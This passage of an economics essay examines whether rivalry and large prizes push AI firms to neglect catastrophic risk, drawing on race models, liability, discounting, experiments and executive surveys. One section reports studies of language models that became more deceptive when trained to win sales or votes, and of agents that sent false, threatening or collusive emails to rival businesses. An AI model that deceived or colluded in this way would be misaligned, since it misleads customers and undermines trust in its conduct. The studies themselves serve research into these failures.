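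But a race can be dangerous even when safety and capabilities don't compete for the same budget. In Gan's model, firms never take computing power away from safety, but racing leaves fewer months for safety research before the most dangerous models arrive. Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge grows with time. When Gan sets that growth to zero, delay only prolongs exposure to existing systems, and even firms under a common rule wouldn't slow down. If researchers can learn to control a powerful model only by studying one, waiting is worth less than Gan's main example suggests. Whether that is the case seems to be the most important open question about all the models in which going slower is better.

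Most of the models also assume that a disaster hits every firm equally. That is reasonable for a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction but doubtful for anything smaller. If one company's AI system shut down a hospital network, that company would face the lawsuits and its rivals might pick up its customers. Bearing more of the risk it created would give it a stronger reason to be careful. Gan's figures give a sense of the effect. When each firm counts all the hazard its own research adds, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33% while the contest continues. However, an accident at one company could lead to public anger and regulation that affect the whole industry, so rivals would share some of the harm from even a medium-sized disaster.

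The weakest assumption in these models is that firms know the risk. In Gan's model, firms know exactly how the hazard depends on their research share, and Fudenberg and Koh treat the hazard as a known function of the technology. Choi and colleagues allow firms to be unsure whether a particular product is safe, but the firms still know the odds. Nobody knows the odds for advanced AI, and the figures Gan cites range from 5% to 75%.

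Ignorance of this kind can make firms misjudge which game they are playing. In the example above, two firms that face a 50% risk but believe it is 10% will both race, although each would willingly stop if it knew the real risk and the other stopped too. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that something similar is happening, because the case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives. If this is right, better evidence about the danger would slow the race even if competition stayed as intense.

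Disagreement about the danger may be worse than shared ignorance of it. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk-taking can last. A single developer that believes the danger is small could therefore determine how much risk several others take, even if they don't share that belief.

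## Models of large prizes, limited losses and discounting

The race models mostly vary the number of firms, what they know and how they can respond. To test the claim about profits, it helps to leave the rivals alone and change only the size of the prize. Suppose a firm already has a business worth *B* and also has a chance *w* of winning a prize Π. A catastrophe, which has probability *q*, would leave the firm with nothing. Its expected payoff is then

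(1 − *q*)(*B* + *w*Π).

### How much risk a bigger prize justifies

As an illustration, with numbers that describe no real company, say that careful testing gives the firm a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance of winning. Rushing raises its chance of winning to 40% but makes a catastrophe more likely. If the prize is worth as much as the business, careful testing has an expected value of 0.99 × 1.3*B*, or 1.287*B*, and rushing has an expected value of (1 − *q*) × 1.4*B*. These are equal when *q* is 8.1%, so a rational firm rushes if the danger is lower than that. Other prizes give other limits:

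| Size of the prize | The firm rushes if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| A tenth of *B* | 2.0% |
| Equal to *B* | 8.1% |
| 10 times *B* | 20.8% |
| 100 times *B* | 25.1% |
| However large | 25.75% |

A bigger prize leads the firm to accept more risk, but the effect levels off because rushing improves the chance of winning by only a third, and even a firm that cares about nothing but the prize has to survive to collect it. Once the prize is worth ten times as much as the business, making it ten times larger again adds about four percentage points to the risk the firm accepts.

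The danger a company will accept depends on the size of the prize relative to the company's current value, not on the dollar amounts. A start-up worth $1 billion that is chasing $10 billion will accept the same danger as a company worth $1 trillion that is chasing $10 trillion. Banking economists use the same reasoning when they argue that a valuable charter makes a bank careful.

This ratio is hard to estimate for an AI company because its market value already includes investors' guess at its future winnings. Some of the existing business might also disappear if the company fell behind. If a firm has such large purchase commitments that losing the race would bankrupt it, its payoff becomes (1 − *q*) × *w* × (*B* + Π), and the limit is 25.75% whatever the size of the prize, the same as if the prize were infinite.

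If rushing doesn't improve the chance of winning, *B* + *w*Π is the same either way, so the firm chooses the less dangerous option whatever the size of the prize. If safety costs money, a larger prize even leads the firm to spend more on it. For a firm with a $10 billion business and a 30% chance of winning, cutting the danger by one percentage point is worth $130 million if the prize is $10 billion and $400 million if it is $100 billion.

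In this example, large profits cause neglect only through rivalry, much as a smaller prize slows the racing firms in Gan's model. The exception is a lone developer that has no safe way to get the prize and must choose between keeping *B* and gambling for *B* + Π. It should gamble as long as *q* is below Π/(*B* + Π), which is 50% when the prize equals the business, 91% when the prize is ten times as large, and closer to 100% as the prize grows further. So a company without rivals could still be reckless if it believed that more testing would never make the technology safer. If waiting a year would lower the danger and the prize would still be there, it has good reason to wait.

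### Harm the firm can't pay for

The formula leaves out losses to other people. Suppose the business is worth $100 billion, the prize is $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost other people $10 trillion. If rushing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, it raises the firm's expected payoff by $54 billion, from $396 billion to $450 billion, and raises the expected loss to others by $900 billion, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the firm had to count those losses as its own, it would rush only when the chance of catastrophe was below 1.9%, instead of 20.8%.

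Liability law is the usual way to make a firm count such losses, but a firm can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this limit. A firm with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 as if it cost $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The limit on liability makes the utility too willing to build the plant and, once the plant is built, too reluctant to spend money on safety. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that destroys the firm, the firm would have nothing left for a court to take.

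Whether a firm takes precautions also depends on the type of liability. Suppose a firm with $100 billion could cause an accident that costs others $1 trillion, and a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of this from 3% to 2%. The precaution is worth $10 billion to the public. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the precaution cuts the firm's expected payment from $3 billion to $2 billion. That saves the firm less than the precaution costs, so it skips it. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. The precaution then saves the firm the full $3 billion, so the firm takes it.

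Shavell found this advantage for negligence in a model where care takes effort but no money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argued that the comparison depends on that assumption. A negligence rule also requires a court to know what proper care is, and there is little agreement on that for frontier AI.

Frontier developers have far more to lose than Shavell's utility. US agencies generally value a life at $10 million when they set safety rules, according to Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school. At that rate, Anthropic's value at its listing, about $1.5 trillion, would cover damages for 150,000 deaths. In practice it would cover far fewer, because the shares would collapse after a disaster on that scale. Liability can therefore still deter accidents that a company would survive, but it adds almost no deterrence against a catastrophe that kills millions.

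Each of the remedies Shavell considered has a weakness. A firm with few assets has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the premium would cover harm it would never have paid for. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly, but if they can't, an insured firm may take even less care than before. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) added that asset requirements can keep out firms with low assets whose activities would be worthwhile.

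Courts could also hold a firm's owners liable, which helps if the owners are rich and can control what the firm does. Amazon and Google could pay for a lot of harm caused by Anthropic, but each owns less than a sixth of it. Safety regulation avoids the problem of limited assets, provided the regulator knows what to require.

### Harm that comes later

Executives may also give a loss less weight because it is far off. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss in ten years counts for 1/1.03<sup>10</sup>, or 74%, of the same loss today. At 15% it counts for 25%. For a loss in 30 years, the figures are 41% and 1.5%.

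Discounting shrinks future profits as well as future harms, so it favours risk-taking only when the profits come before the harm. If a product earns money in two years and does damage in ten, a dollar of damage counts for 79% as much as a dollar of profit at the 3% rate and 33% as much at the 15% rate. But if the catastrophe would come at the same time as the prize, as it does in most race models, the discount rate doesn't affect how a company weighs one against the other.

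Companies often use high discount rates because investors want extra return for uncertain profits. Applying the same extra percentage to an uncertain loss is a mistake. It makes the loss look smaller because it is uncertain, whereas a firm that dislikes risk should give such a loss more weight.

There is also a rational reason why people who expect advanced AI might discount more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that the prospect of very fast growth raises interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later see less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. Expecting extinction has the same effect, since nobody needs savings after it. In the simplest version, the real interest rate is

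*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *h*,

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that pushes growth above 30% a year. At 30% growth the rate would be 31%, and a loss in ten years would count for about 7%.

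Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and professional forecasts for 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth raises long-term rates. But in an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so investors either didn't expect transformative AI soon or were wrong. Expected growth can't have raised market discount rates much at that time, though an executive who disagreed with the market might still have used a higher rate.

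Marginal Revolution's blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory that AI-driven growth would raise rates, because growth can take different forms. If it brought new goods, such as a cure for ageing, people might well save for them. Competition for wealth could also raise rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before AI arrives because their wealth will determine how much automated labour they control. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

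None of this justifies discounting deaths as heavily as money. Richer people put a higher dollar value on their lives, and in the standard model that value grows at least fast enough to cancel the part of the interest rate that comes from economic growth. The only remaining reasons to discount future deaths are impatience and the chance that everyone will already be dead by then. If impatience is 1% a year, a death in ten years counts for about 90% of a death today. A company that discounts its future legal bills at 7% a year may be calculating correctly for its shareholders while giving far too little weight to the deaths behind those bills.

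### What a whole society should accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones also used the value of life to study how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so society should continue. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Once it is worth ten, the expected loss equals the gain and society should stop.

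When society should stop using AI depends on γ. With γ at 1 (log utility), it should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't start at all, even with log utility. Jones described these yearly risks as "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer changes with the assumptions.

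In a second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the largest risk it should accept:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ (the coefficient of relative risk aversion) at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra wealth soon adds little to people's wellbeing. A firm that maximises expected profit has no such reason to stop, since it values its second trillion dollars as much as its first. A gamble can therefore raise the expected value of a company's shares and still be bad for the people who own them. Jones (2025) also asked, in a slide about the 33% result, whether entrepreneurs might be less risk averse than most people. If so, they would be acting on an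 unusual preference rather than making a mistake.

The figures in the last column make it harder to accuse AI companies of neglect. If AI would halve the death rate, a society that thought carefully about the danger might accept a risk of extinction above 25%. An executive who expects AI to cure cancer could therefore accept a large risk in good faith. However, Jones left out the option of making AI safer first, and he treated a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people would consider it worse.

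In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across 10 million simulations, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson notes that even 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

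No company acting only in its own interest would spend as much on reducing risk as society needs. A company worth $1.5 trillion should pay at most $15 billion to remove a one-time 1% chance of its own destruction. If a life is valued at $10 million, each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of death. That is about $34 trillion for the whole country, over 2,000 times what the company should pay. A monopolist would have the same reason to underspend, so the gap between what society needs and what AI companies spend, however large, is poor evidence that competition leads them to neglect risk.

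### Gambling knowingly and misjudging the odds

The examples so far assume that the firm knows the odds. The firm whose prize is ten times its business should rush only if the danger is below 20.8%. If the real danger is 30% but the firm believes it is 15%, it rushes, and its expected payoff is 3.5*B* instead of the 3.96*B* it would get from careful testing. Better information would lead this firm to test carefully and make it better off. If the danger really is 15%, the firm rushes knowing the risk, and only different payoffs would stop it.

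The economist Roland Bénabou developed a theory of why such errors can persist. People enjoy looking forward to a good future, so they have a reason to avoid or explain away bad news, even though they make worse decisions as a result. Denial does the least harm to someone whose own decision has little effect on the outcome. It can also spread through an organisation, because facing the facts is more painful when colleagues who ignore them are making things worse.

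On this theory, a large prize could cause neglect even without rivals, because people would rather believe a project is safe when it will make them rich. But they also lose more from a mistake when more is at stake, so the theory doesn't guarantee that judgement gets worse as the prize grows. Rivalry probably reduces the losses from denial, because an executive who is sure that competitors will go ahead anyway loses very little by being wrong about the danger.

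Overconfidence is a different kind of error. In Gilson's article, Jones imagines each AI lab reasoning that the race will go on regardless and that "maybe I'm safer than the other people". The labs can't all be safer than each other. Suppose three labs each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they win, but each believes its own chance is 5% and the others' is 10%. Each thinks it makes the world safer by taking part, but the chance of catastrophe is 10% whoever wins.

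People can be overconfident without the prospect of a large prize. Those who thought the danger was unmanageable may have been less likely to start an AI company, so founders could be unusually optimistic before they earned anything. The psychological version of the profits claim is true only if larger expected profits would lead the same person to judge the danger to be lower.

### Would a promise to share the winnings help?

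If the size of the prize encourages firms to rush, one remedy is to make the prize smaller. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to give away much of their profits if those profits become extremely large. They mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether the clause would also make the race safer.

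They added the clause to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which enmity measures how much worse it is for a firm if a rival wins. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, enmity is multiplied by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*),

where *d* measures how much a firm dislikes giving the money away. It is 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. With two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a 23% chance of disaster when everyone's capability is public. If *d* is 0.4, pledging half the prize lowers this to 15%, and pledging all of it lowers it to zero. Oddly, each firm is slightly worse off with the half pledge than with none, but better off with the full pledge, because the gain in safety is worth more than the money.

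The clause looks weaker in the worked example. If the prize is ten times the value of the business and the firm puts no value on donations, pledging half the prize reduces the risk the firm will accept from 20.8% to only 17.5%. If the prize is 100 times the value of the business, the same pledge reduces that risk by about half a percentage point. When the prize is that large, changes in its size have little effect on the risk the firm will accept, so a pledge matters only if it covers nearly all of the prize.

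A clause committing a firm to donate half its prize works better if the firm cares where the money goes. Suppose the firm values each donated dollar at 60 cents and every rival has also signed. Half the prize will then go to good causes whoever wins, and the firm will rush only if the danger is below about 9%. If the firm signs alone, the limit is 19.9%, so signing has almost no effect. Bova and colleagues therefore make the clause binding only once every competitor has joined.

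Even then, the clause covers only extreme profits, so a developer that fears bankruptcy if it comes second would still race for ordinary revenue. The clause also does not make a firm account for the harm a catastrophe would do to outsiders.

The firms also have to believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues found that firms seldom have reason to abandon the clause altogether after learning who is ahead, though the leader may want a weaker one. But O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with enormous profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A firm gives up little by signing while such profits seem remote, but the temptation to break the promise grows as they get closer. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped its investors' profits, and it has since dropped the cap.

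## Experiments on competition, stakes and risk-taking

People often behave differently from the firms in race models, and experiments can show how. Experiments can also identify causes better than company records can, because the experimenter randomly assigns who faces a rival. An experiment has to vary whether people compete to test the claim about rivalry, and how much they could gain to test the claim about profits, but the experiment most like an AI race varies neither.

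### Does competition make people behave worse?

In an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, participants could take money and let a mouse die, or give up the money and save the mouse. More of them gave up the money when they decided alone than when they competed in a market. Follow-up experiments with other designs had inconclusive results, so it wasn't clear whether competition or the particular set-up caused the difference.

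*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports 45 online experiments, each comparing a group that competed with a group that didn't. Research teams submitted 95 designs, from which Huber and colleagues picked 50 at random and ran the 45 for which the teams delivered software. In all, 18,123 people took part, about 400 per design.

The experiments differed a lot in design. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each answer they claimed to have got right. Those in the competing group earned another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than someone else, so lying could help them win. In another, people competed for £10 at a dull task with sliders on a screen, then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

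On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, less than half the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The results also varied more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. On that estimate, competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30% of designs. Individually, four designs showed clear harm and one showed a clear improvement. In the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly, competition had no clear effect on average.

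The rivalry claim is about competition in which cutting corners helps a firm win. In 26 of the 45 designs, cutting corners helped participants win. Huber and colleagues found no sign that competition did more harm in those designs, although they had too few designs to detect a modest difference.

This is evidence for the rivalry claim, since the experimenters varied competition, but the effect is tiny. There is also good reason to distrust any single experiment on the subject, because Huber and colleagues calculated that one randomly chosen design could easily give an effect anywhere between −0.48 and +0.31, which covers both serious harm and a clear benefit.

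### A simplified AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports one such experiment, whose main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each player took the role of a company in a technology race and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

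The player who had taken the most steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. An unsafe choice therefore earned 1.4 points more in that round than a safe one, whatever the rival did.

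Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% maximum, a player who chose the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Working out the expected earnings for a race of exactly nine rounds makes the incentives easier to see:

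| How the two players behave | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| This player always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| This player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| This player unsafe in all rounds but one, rival always unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Against a rival who always plays safe, a player can win the whole prize with a single unsafe move, which carries little danger even under the 90% cap. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, the 90% cap makes it better to come second deliberately, because the loser keeps the points from each round and faces no danger. An unsafe choice in this game is therefore not necessarily reckless, since it may have the higher expected payoff.

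Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose unsafe less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and they expected players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe. Instead, players chose unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

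Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10% cap, under which unsafe play rose to 64%. That fits the idea that people take more risks when the danger is low, but these players were recruited later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% under the 60% cap. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference in unsafe play was no longer significant.

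The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, done after the predictions had failed. The clearest is that players copied each other. If the rival had just played unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. However, the type of analysis registered in advance gives each pair its own baseline, and with that method the estimated effect for players who had just played safe was less than half as large as in the main analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

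The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. On raw averages, players who were behind chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. A more detailed regression shows more unsafe play by those who were behind, but only after a round in which both players had been safe, and this result is significant in one version (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate has the opposite sign.

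Fernández Domingos and Han never varied competition, so their experiment can't show that it causes unsafe play, even if the results about copying and falling behind are solid. Every participant had a rival, and the prize was always £2. A person playing alone might have chosen the unsafe option just as often to collect the extra 1.4 points. The researchers list this as a limitation, but still conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, which goes further than the data support.

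The copying result is relevant to race models in which each firm stops only if its rival stops. If people tend to match what a rival has just done, a company could make its rivals more or less careful by its own example, and the experiment is consistent with both effects.

### Falling behind and steeper prizes

Someone who is losing might take more risks because a safe move can leave them with no chance of winning. Suppose a contestant is two points behind with one turn left, and the leader has finished. A safe move earns one point for certain. A gamble has a 25% chance of earning three points and otherwise earns nothing, so it earns 0.75 points on average. If the contest pays only £1 a point, the gamble is worth 25 pence less than the safe move. But only the gamble gives the contestant a chance of finishing first, so it becomes the better choice if first place pays over £1 more than second.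 If first place pays £10 more, the gamble is worth £2.25 more than the safe move on average.

Results from experiments on tournaments are mostly consistent with this reasoning. Fernández Domingos and Han review a series of experiments in which people often took greater risks when risk improved their standing against others, when they had little chance of winning, or when more of the prize went to the winner. The effect varied with the rules, the contestants' gender and whether they had won or lost before, among other factors.

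Professional sport offers larger rewards than laboratory experiments. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim rank, risk taking, and performance in dynamic tournaments*, studied weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it, so the risk an athlete chose can be measured separately from how well the lift went. Athletes just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those far behind took less. This fits Dafoe's definition of competitive pressure as a slope. On this evidence, a developer in close second place is a bigger worry than one far behind.

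Tournament experiments are better evidence for the rivalry claim than the AI-race experiment is, because some of them did vary how the prize was divided. They also help explain why a winner-take-most market might be worse than one with the same total profit spread across several firms. In most of these contests, however, competitors risk only a bad score. A weightlifter who attempts too much, for example, just fails the lift. Such contests don't show whether the same person would gamble as readily with other people's safety.

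### Do larger sums make people less honest?

Studies of whether people lie or steal more when they can gain more money have had mixed results. These studies are the closest thing to a test of whether larger expected profits lead AI companies to neglect long-term risk.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments on dishonesty. In a typical one, participants roll a die in private and earn more if they report a higher number. The size of the reward was one of the factors that affected dishonesty, but the conclusions partly depended on the task. The analysis also found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that journals had probably favored striking results over dull ones.

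One explanation for the disagreement is that people care about being found out. In *Incentives and Cheating* (2017), Kajackaite and Gneezy compared two versions of the die game. In one, the experimenter might have been able to discover the real roll, and offering more money didn't increase lying. In the other, participants thought of a number, rolled the die and reported whether the two matched. Nobody could check which number they had thought of, and offering more money did increase lying.

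In a field experiment by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (*Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, 2019), employees were more likely to contact the owner of a wallet handed in as lost if it held more money. Assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those with the equivalent of about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets held about $94, the rates were 46% with no money, 61% with $13 and 72% with $94. Neither members of the public nor professional economists had predicted this pattern.

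Cohn and colleagues attributed the result to people's concern for the owner and their dislike of seeing themselves as thieves, both of which get stronger as the sum grows. People were also more likely to return a wallet if it contained a key, which was useful only to the owner.

A larger sum can make people more honest when the harm grows along with the gain and taking the money is plainly theft. Neither condition fits long-term AI risk very well. An executive who cuts a month of testing has no particular victim in mind and can honestly believe that the model is safe. Outsiders also can't easily tell how careful the testing was, so the decision is more like reporting a number that nobody can check than deciding whether to return a wallet. The claim that larger expected profits lead to neglect is therefore more plausible for neglect that an executive can explain away than for open wrongdoing.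 But the sums in these experiments were far smaller than those at stake for AI companies, and even the fullest wallet held less than $100.

### Language models trained to win customers

Competition might also make AI products less safe even if no executive chooses this. A company that keeps adjusting its model to please customers could end up with one that misleads them, because misleading messages sell. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

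The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages, and a panel of 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to produce more messages like the winners. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the panel had thought. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful throughout.

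Afterwards, another language model checked the messages for false or harmful content. This table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Type of content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
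| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

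The figures in El and Zou's summary sound much more dramatic because they are relative increases, mostly from a low base. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The 188.6% is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the pairs also combine different runs. For instance, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation is Qwen's. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%, so using Llama for both figures would make that result look worse.

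A bigger problem is that more deception didn't reliably go with more success. Qwen's sales pitches hardly won more often after training, yet misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57%, depending on the method. On social media, Llama became more popular and spread less disinformation. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the same models before training, so some of the change might come from retraining rather than from learning what wins. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have been a useful comparison.

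The results also changed when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by biography. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people would reward false claims they could check.

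There doesn't yet seem to be a direct replication, though several related studies point in a similar direction. The largest, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,583 emails that 13 more capable models sent one another while running rival vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The models' instructions were to run the business profitably and didn't mention deception or collusion. About 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude.

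Most of those emails contained false claims, many about payments, but it isn't clear how many were lies. The models' recorded reasoning was available for 218 of the flagged emails and confirmed a bad intention in only 33, although those records are incomplete. Much as in the human race experiment, misconduct tended to follow earlier misconduct, and the odds of a bad email were 1.65 times as high if the other business had recently sent one. Li and colleagues found no detectable effect of falling revenue, which counts against the idea that financial pressure drove the behaviour. Again, every model had competitors, so the 12.6% can't be compared with a rate for models that had none.

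*Toolflation* (2026) reports that AI agents selling software tools distorted the market without anyone telling them to. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that models bidding against each other deceived by default in most cases. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5 fabricate more but didn't improve its chance of winning. If customers don't reward deception, competition gives developers no reason to tolerate it and might even help remove it.

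All these studies involve harms that a customer or regulator could notice. They suggest that a developer under commercial pressure should test its models for dishonesty after every round of training, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would spend too little on preventing a catastrophe.

### From a £2 prize to a company

Experiments with small payments can still show whether people copy a rival or take more risks when they are behind, so the small payments are a less serious weakness than they first appear. But these experiments can't show how strong those reactions would be with billions of dollars at stake. People might think harder and become more careful, or they might give in to the temptation. The wallet experiment suggests that guesses about the effect of higher stakes are unreliable.

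In the AI-race experiment, which took about 20 minutes, players learned at the end whether they had suffered a setback, and the setback hurt only them. With long-term risk, the harm comes years later and also falls on other people. An experiment could easily include harm to strangers, for example by taking money from a charity whenever an unsafe player had a setback, but it couldn't make players wait ten years for the outcome.

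Companies also make decisions in groups, unlike a person at a computer in an experiment. A release involves engineers, lawyers, a chief executive and sometimes a board, any of whom might object. That could make a firm more careful than its most ambitious employee. But *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments in which groups behaved more selfishly than individuals and closer to game theory's predictions. If firms resemble those groups, the race models may describe companies better than they describe individual participants in experiments.

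The people who run AI companies aren't a random sample either. Huber and colleagues measured the average reaction to competition among people who had signed up for online studies. In a market, firms that react to competition by cutting corners may grow faster, attract more investment and make more of the decisions. A small average effect could therefore understate the danger, because the outcome of a race may depend on the few who react most strongly.

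## Studies of how executives weigh the future

Researchers can't randomly assign how much competition executives of large companies face or how much they stand to gain, so they have asked executives what they would do, tracked their share sales and compared injury records across workplaces. Most of this research tests for short-termism, which means giving up more valuable later results for less valuable earlier ones. An executive who sacrifices next year's earnings to improve this quarter's is unlikely to worry much about a harm ten years away. But a company that plans decades ahead for its own profits can still ignore the harm it does to outsiders, so a lack of short-termism wouldn't rule out neglect of long-term risk.

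### What finance executives say they would do

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed finance executives at 401 companies in late 2003. Most answered an emailed questionnaire, and about a third filled in a paper version at a conference in New York. The researchers also interviewed 20 executives.

About 80% of the executives surveyed said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value, and 78% would give up some value to make earnings smoother.

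One question described a project with a return of 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%, so it would benefit shareholders, but it would also lower the quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would make it miss them.

The target may not be the only reason for this. When the company was going to miss the forecast by 50 cents anyway, the chance of accepting the project was even lower, at about 52%. Graham and colleagues had expected more executives to accept it in that case, since they no longer had a target to protect. Many executives seem to dislike lowering earnings at any time.

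The executives interviewed said that investors see narrowly missing an earnings target as a sign of hidden trouble, because a healthy company can usually find another cent or two per share. They worried much more about the share price and their own careers than about bonuses. Technology companies were more likely than others to turn down a project that would make them miss an earnings target.

The survey figures show only what respondents thought they would do to hit a target, usually at a small or moderate cost, though several executives said in interviews that they had made real sacrifices. Only about one in ten of the people approached responded. The main questions weren't about safety, although cutting maintenance can make a workplace more dangerous.

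### Why managers can be short-sighted when investors aren't

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers will be short-sighted even if investors mark down the shares of companies that inflate their earnings.

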